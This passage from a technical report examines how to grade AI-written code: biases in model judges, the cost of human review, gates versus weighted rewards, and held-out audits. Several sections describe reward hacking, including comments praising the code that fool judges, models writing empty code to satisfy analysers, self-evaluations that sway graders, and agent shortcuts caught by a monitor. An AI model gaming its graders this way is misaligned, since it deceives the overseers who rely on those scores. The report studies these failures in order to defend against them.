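*Beyond Pass@k* reports a more favorable result. It combines readability, style and ease of review into one score, using reviews by 120 developers. Across six model families, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. This result doesn't justify replacing judgments of quality with a count of passing tests. If each family is one data point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Even if the correlation were perfect, pass rates would only show which family writes better code on average, which wouldn't help a reviewer choose between two programs that both pass.

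### Comments, names, length and order

A judge should give the same verdict on two programs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the question. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this for correctness. They took 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong solutions to programming-contest problems in five languages and asked six models whether each solution was correct. They then made superficial edits and asked again. Every model's accuracy shifted. These are the results for Python from three of the judges:

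| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, unedited | With a comment saying "correct code" | With random 24-letter variable names | Correct programs accepted, unedited | With a comment that misdescribes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 84.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 64.2% | 48.7% |

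Random names made the code harder to read, yet all three judges accepted more of the wrong programs. The study's other three models were GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the problem.

Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. With the "correct code" comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became almost twice as likely to accept wrong programs, but it also accepted more correct ones, so its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%. A team looking only at accuracy would conclude that the comment was harmless.

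The six models are old, and the study concerns correctness, which a team would normally check with tests. A misleading comment is a readability fault, so a judge of readability should react to it. But a comment that praises the code is irrelevant to correctness or readability, and a coding agent can easily add one. A model can find such weaknesses during training without anyone intending it, and Scale Labs describes judges used in training whose scores kept rising while the true quality fell.

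A newer study, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, April 2026), used two small Qwen models (3 and 4 billion parameters) and a larger commercial GPT model as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers to the same task. The researchers left the code unchanged and added a note about one or both answers, for example that most developers preferred one answer's style. When the task was to write tests, a distracting note about presentation lowered the GPT judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

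Length is one of these cues. For both Qwen judges, a note that made one answer appear more thorough or detailed shifted the choice considerably toward that answer. Kadam warns that length bias in model judges matters for readability scores, because generated code is often longer than necessary. A judge that prefers long answers will reward this excess code when it should detect it as a fault. A team can check for this bias by adding pointless comments or an unused function to some patches and grading them again.

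The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Suppose the better program wins 90% of the time when the judge sees it first and 60% when the judge sees it second. The average accuracy is 75%, but the order decides the verdict in at least 30% of pairs. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard recommend presenting every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. If the two verdicts conflict, the team can treat the pair as a tie or ask a person.

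*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) presents a judge that combines several assessments. On four datasets, its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than the scores of any other method tested. Combining assessments cancels errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. All three judges in the table accepted more wrong programs when a comment praised the code, so a majority vote among them would probably do the same.

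### What human review costs

People are slow and expensive in comparison. At one minute each, CoReEval's 1.4 million ratings would take a person 23,000 hours, or about 12 working years. Reviewing a real patch takes longer and needs someone who knows the project. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited maintainers by email to review agents' patches, paid them by the hour and added a bonus when their peers rated a review as high quality.

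Expert graders also disagree. Those maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had once merged. How much people disagree also depends on the question. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had people rate written summaries of code and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on whether a summary covered what the code does, and 0.58 and 0.57 on whether it was concise. These people rated text rather than code, but code reviewers would probably also agree more on specific questions of fact than on style.

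Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. If any two raters' scores correlate at $\rho$ and their errors are independent, the average of $k$ raters correlates with the average of a very large panel at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

The figure of about 0.5 for a single rater implies a $\rho$ of 0.25. Three raters then reach 0.71, five reach 0.79 and nine reach 0.87. A team that calibrates a model judge against one colleague's opinion therefore has a poor target. Five colleagues provide a much better one, but the team then has to pay for five reviews of every example.

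In FrontierCode, people write grading criteria instead of reviewing each patch. At 40 hours per task, the first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. One model at one reasoning setting produces 750 patches, because it attempts each task five times. If a maintainer needed 20 minutes per patch, reviewing them all would take 250 hours, so the rubrics would start to save time after 24 such batches. A benchmark or training run easily reaches that number, but a company that receives one patch for each new task never will, so it should write a few general criteria for the whole project and have a person read the most important patches.

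### When judgment is worth its errors

People and models are most useful as graders where acceptable solutions differ too much for a fixed rule to cover. For example, nobody can list every good name for a variable, and a design can fit a project in many ways.

Reviewers must also agree enough for their judgments to serve as a standard. Most programmers would object to a list of invoices called `customers`, so a team can collect examples of such names, measure how often a model judge finds them and decide whether that is good enough. Model judges have done well on some narrow questions of this kind. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, GPT-5 made few mistakes when deciding whether a short program contained hard-coded answers. Design is harder to grade because reviewers who expect a program to develop in different ways will disagree, and a model trained or prompted to match their average opinion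 will not match any individual reviewer's. If they still disagree after the team has explained its plans, the person responsible for the project has to decide.

An imperfect judge is also more useful for comparing agents than for accepting patches. With a correlation of 0.25, a judge's score for a single patch is almost useless, but random errors mostly cancel out over 1,000 patches from each of two agents. Grading more patches doesn't remove bias, though. If one agent writes longer code and the judge gives longer code higher scores, a larger sample will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

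## Combining the checks into one acceptance rule or reward

A team that checks a patch for speed, security, readability and tampering has to combine the results into one decision or reward. It first has to choose a check for each requirement. In the table below, a "separate check" is an automatic check that applies a fixed rule other than matching an expected output.

| Requirement | Check | Reason |
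|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Output test | Someone can write down the expected output |
| Authorisation | Output test | A test can try the action as the wrong user and expect a refusal |
| Latency and memory | Separate check | Fast and slow versions return the same output, so a tool must measure the run |
| No injection | Separate check | An exploit test shows whether an attack works |
| No secret-dependent timing | Separate check | The leak appears only in a comparison between runs |
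| Tests left alone | Separate check | A comparison with a trusted copy finds any edit |
| Environment left alone | Separate check | File comparisons and access logs show what the agent touched |
| No duplicated code | Fixed rule, then judgment | A detector finds the copies, and a reviewer decides whether they should stay separate |
| No unrelated edits | Fixed rule, then judgment | A file list catches stray edits, and a reviewer can allow a wider scope |
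| Clear naming | Judgment | Only a reader who understands the program can tell that a name misleads |
| Design that suits later changes | Judgment | The right design depends on the team's plans |

### Weighted sums and gates

The simplest way to combine the results is a weighted sum. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.6, security 0.2 and readability 0.2, and each check gives 1 or 0. Two patches pass the tests. One is readable but has an injection flaw, and the other is secure but hard to read:

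$$0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8$$

The sum gives both patches 0.8, although most teams would rather tidy up the second than release the first. If security is a gate instead, any patch that fails it scores 0. The first patch fails, while the second still scores 0.8.

Changing the weights solves only part of the problem. With weights of 0.3 for security and 0.1 for readability, the secure patch scores 0.9 and the insecure patch scores 0.7, so the insecure patch still gets most of the credit. A weighted sum can also reward a patch that does nothing. An empty file has no vulnerabilities or bad names, so it scores 0.4 under the original weights.

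A team can treat some criteria as gates and give the rest weights, as Lu and colleagues do in FrontierCode, where the gates are called blockers. A requirement suits a gate if nothing else could make up for a violation and the check rarely rejects good code. Requirements for security and against tampering usually meet the first condition. A model's opinion of variable names is a poor gate because other strengths can make up for bad names and the model would reject good code too often.

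### What gates cost

Each gate wrongly rejects some good patches, and these errors accumulate. Suppose the false rejection rates are 1% for the output tests, 2% for the exploit tests, 2% for a timing limit, 5% for a scope limit and 15% for a model judge. If the errors are independent, a good patch passes all five gates with probability

$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 0.77$$

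Without the judge, it would be 0.90. A team can therefore keep the first four checks as gates and have a person review the patches that the judge flags.

Gates can also leave an agent with little to learn from. Some common training methods generate several solutions to the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every solution scores zero, the agent learns nothing from that problem. Suppose half of an agent's solutions pass the tests but only 5% pass every gate. In a group of eight, there is a 0.4% chance that no solution passes the tests (0.5⁸), but a 66% chance that no solution passes every gate (0.95⁸).

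*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding a model only when its program passes every test with giving partial credit for the share of tests passed. Partial credit gave a training signal on more problems but did not reliably produce a better model. Solutions that pass different parts of a test suite can pull the model in conflicting directions, and passing more tests does not always bring a program closer to being correct. The study covers only output tests, but partial credit for quality checks could have the same problems.

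The acceptance rule and the training reward don't have to be the same. A team can give partial credit during training and still apply strict gates before merging code.

### What an imperfect judge adds

Suppose 30% of the patches that pass the tests are unacceptable for some other reason. A judge flags 80% of the unacceptable patches and 15% of the good ones. For 1,000 patches, this gives:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
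|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Good | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the flags are right (240/345). The judge reduces the share of bad patches among those accepted from 30% to about 9% (60/655), but it also rejects 105 good ones. A person could recover most of those by reviewing the flagged patches, which are about a third of the total.

As with rare cheating, a smaller share of flags is correct when fewer patches are unacceptable. If only 10% of patches are unacceptable, that share falls to 37%.

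### What happens when an agent trains against the judge

These rates apply to patches like the ones on which the team measured them. Training changes the patches. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

An agent can exploit the bias by producing more of whatever the judge overrates.

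Suppose the 60 bad patches that the judge accepted all share a feature that fools it, such as a comment praising the code. The judge always accepts bad patches with this feature and always rejects those without it, like the other 240. It wrongly rejects some good patches at random. In each round of training, the agent learns to produce the same mix of patches that the judge accepted in the previous round.

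| Rounds of training | Patches the judge accepts | Patches that are actually bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 30% |
| 1 | 86% | 9% |
| 5 | 87% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 30% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the bad patches that the judge can detect. Every remaining bad patch has the feature that fools the judge. The judge accepts all of these but only 85% of the good patches, so each further round increases the share of bad ones. By the tenth round, the agent is as bad as it was at the start, while the judge's acceptance rate has kept rising.

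If the judge's misses were random, training would keep helping, and only 2% of patches would be bad after the second round. Real judges make both random and consistent errors, and the experiments with misleading comments and variable names showed that at least some of their errors are consistent enough to exploit.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for answers to health and research questions rather than code. A cheap judge supplied the training reward, and a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model's answers at intervals. The cheap judge's score kept rising, but the stronger judge's score peaked and then fell, ending 22 points below its peak on one set of research questions. The stronger judge may have biases of its own, so the drop is good but not conclusive evidence that the answers got worse. The paper proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria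 at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric's defects before training starts.

A model may also try to influence its grader directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. A model submitting a patch could put such an evaluation in a comment or in the change description.

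Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions can exploit a judge's bias even without training, because the top scorer is likely to be one that the judge overrates. In Kadam's experiments, two Gemma models generated several solutions to each problem, and an automatic ranking based on analysers chose one. As the number of solutions rose, the chosen solutions had fewer analyser warnings but passed the hidden tests of one benchmark less often.

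### Evidence that quality measures get gamed

Most studies of code quality would not detect this kind of damage. Kadam's October 2026 review covers 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 (11%) measured any of these qualities beyond the one their technique was meant to improve. Many more (84%) measured correctness. Even so, the studies did not report the effect on correctness for nearly three in ten of the techniques that improved their target quality.

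The review also collects cases where code satisfied a measure without being good. In one study, effectively empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index and no warnings about poor structure. In another, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

Kadam then tested ten techniques under the same conditions. One was the analyser loop mentioned earlier, which sends warnings back to the model. The table compares it with a single attempt and with "best of four", which generates four solutions, discards any that fail the example tests in the prompt, and keeps the one with the fewest serious warnings. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scores from 1 to 5.

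| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: single attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop | Judge's score: single attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

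The loop removed more than 60% of the issues found in a single attempt, and the judge rated its code above the single attempt's for three of the four models. For every model, though, the judge rated the loop's code below best of four, which had about twice as many issues as the loop. A second judge, from OpenAI, also preferred best of four to the loop for three models and showed no clear preference for the fourth. Human raters also favored best of four, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

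Best of four also did well against more elaborate techniques. Kadam compared it with quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieved examples, each using four model calls. On measures that the ranking didn't use, best of four matched or beat each technique in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. In a wider test of 66 published techniques on one model, 22 were clearly worse than a best-of-four baseline and the rest showed no clear difference, except for one that was clearly better. Chance alone would produce about two clear wins. A team should therefore try generating a few solutions and picking the best before it builds anything more complicated.

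The review is a single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts and extracted the data, and the author reviewed its decisions. A colleague of the author checked a sample and disagreed with about a fifth of the entries on whether a technique had helped or harmed. The review excludes another 687 reports because no full text was available. The count of 70 is therefore approximate, but only a large error would change the conclusion. The screening and data extraction also helped determine which 66 techniques were in the wider test, but not how well they performed in it.

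Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) report a more favorable result for feedback in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. They told agents, mid-task, which of the functions the agents had changed exceeded a complexity limit. This significantly reduced structural erosion (the concentration of complexity in a few functions) without affecting held-out test results. The test results are independent evidence that the feedback did not harm correctness. The fall in erosion is less surprising, because erosion is calculated from the same complexity metric that the agents were told to reduce.

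Rubrics can also help choose between solutions. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the project and writes a rubric, which a model then uses to score several patches without running them. On SWE-bench Verified, the patches chosen this way for one Qwen model resolved 54.2% of the tasks, at least 3.5 points more than the best alternative. The benchmark's tests determined which tasks counted as resolved, so the experiment shows that rubrics can help find working patches, but not that the chosen patches were more readable.

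### Training on tests and quality together

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards: the share of tests passed, a score of 1 if an analyser found no problems and 0 otherwise, and a weighted sum of the two. Under every reward, code that failed to run scored −1.

These results are for a model with 7 billion parameters. The analyser looks for injection flaws on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks. On APPS+, a set of programming problems, it looks for faults such as missing type annotations and unreachable code.

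| Reward | SafeSQL: works | No flaw found | Both | APPS+: works | No fault found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65% | 88% | 59% | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Quality only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Tests and quality | 86% | 100% | 86% | 67% | 92% | 62% |

Training on tests alone made the model much better at writing working database code but much worse at writing secure code. The share of code with no detected flaw fell from 88% to 6%, and it also fell steeply in the two smaller models. Joining user text into a query may be an easier way to get the right rows. This is strong evidence that a reward suite that ignores a requirement can make code worse on that requirement.

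Training on quality alone had the opposite problem. In an early experiment, the model learned to write empty code or only comments. In the main experiments, the smallest model ended training with no detected faults in 99.8% of its APPS+ solutions, but only 4.4% of its solutions worked.

The combined reward did best on both requirements together, even though it was a weighted sum. A weighted sum gives partial credit to programs that fail a requirement, but its highest score still goes to a program that meets every requirement. That may be enough for training if the model can find such programs, but not for an acceptance rule, which has to work on any program the agent submits.

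The models were small, wrote single answers rather than working as agents, and date from 2025 or earlier. The same analysers supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the 100% for SafeSQL means only that the analyser found no problems.

Kadam repeated this kind of training with independent measures. Two Gemma models received a reward only for solutions that passed the tests and had no analyser warnings, so each check acted as a gate. With best-of-four sampling, the trained models' solutions had 6 to 7 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than the original models' solutions. The independent measures changed much less. The judge's score clearly rose for only one model, and results did not clearly differ on tests that required code to be both working and secure. On HumanEval+, correctness rose by 6.5 points for the smaller model and fell by 5.7 for the larger. Neither model's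 correctness clearly changed on newer contest problems or agent tasks.

Training can also penalise how an agent reached its solution. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes coding agents that trained with a monitor, which searched their actions for shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. The monitor reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. The researchers regularly had another agent look for new kinds of shortcut and added them to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

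| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The rise in clean passes suggests that the monitor made the agent better, but a team that looked only at test results would conclude the opposite, because the total pass rate fell by almost 8 points. However, the same monitor shaped the reward and decided which passes were clean, so the agent may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect.

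The same researchers trained models to build web pages, whose appearance tests can't measure. When a judge scored the source code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Code length stayed stable with a second judge, which scored recordings of a program clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page. Fine-tuning a model on pages that this second judge selected raised the model's score on the company's human-rated benchmark from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than a rise in the judge's own score, because people did the rating.

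### Keeping one measure out of the reward

A team can detect this kind of gaming only if it has a measure that the agent hasn't trained against. The team should therefore keep at least one measure of each requirement out of the reward. The table gives some possible pairs.

| Requirement | In the reward | Kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Tests of single features | Tests that combine features |
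| Speed | Instruction counts on a fixed workload | Elapsed time on a new workload |
| Security | An analyser and known exploits | New exploits by someone else |
| Readability | A linter and a model judge | Ratings by people |
| Maintainability | Limits on complexity and duplication | Whether a later change succeeds |
| No tampering | Rules applied to the access log | Review of a sample of transcripts |

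Slow checks fit well in the last column because the team needs them only occasionally. For example, Patel and colleagues have an agent try to build on the submitted code. This is too slow to run on every training attempt, but the team could use it to compare the trained agent with the version before training.

The two measures should have different weaknesses. Kadam used Pylint and Bandit in the analyser loop and SonarQube to count the remaining issues, but SonarQube also received reports from Pylint and Bandit, so its counts were not fully independent. Two model judges can also share a bias, even if they come from different companies.

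A held-out measure gradually loses its value if the team uses it to make choices. For example, if the team trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best human ratings, that version's ratings will probably be too high because the team used them to select it. New ratings of the released version would give a fairer estimate.

### Auditing a sample by hand

The judge's error rates come from a particular set of patches, so the team has to measure them again as the agent changes. The most direct way is to have people read a random sample of patches. In the earlier example, 9% of accepted patches were bad. If reviewers read 100 accepted patches and find nine bad ones, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a return to 30%, but not a rise from 9% to 12%.

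The sample should include rejected patches too. In the same example, 105 of the 345 flagged patches were good. If the team never reads rejected patches, it won't know that the judge is rejecting good work, and the agent may learn to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

Reviewers should not know the judge's verdict, because it could influence theirs. At least some patches need two reviewers, because if reviewers disagree with each other, a mismatch between the judge and one of them doesn't show that the judge is wrong.

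### Reporting quality with and without the failures

A quality score can cover all the submitted programs or only those that pass the tests. The choice can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each submit 100 programs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests | 60 | 90 |
| Passing programs with no warnings | 35 | 63 |
| Failing programs with no warnings | 40 | 2 |
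| No warnings, all programs | 75% | 65% |
| No warnings, passing programs only | 58% | 70% |

Agent A leads when all programs are counted, because its 40 failures are short stubs with nothing to criticise, but Agent B leads when only usable programs are counted. Kadam recommends reporting both figures, though the re-evaluation gives its maintainability scores only for all outputs combined.

Counting only passing programs has its own bias, because an agent that solves only easy tasks tends to have simpler and cleaner passing code. Comparing agents on the tasks that both solved reduces this bias. The pass rate also has to appear beside the quality scores. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the smallest model trained only on quality had no detected faults in 99.8% of all its APPS+ solutions and in 100% of the working ones, but fewer than one in twenty of its solutions worked.
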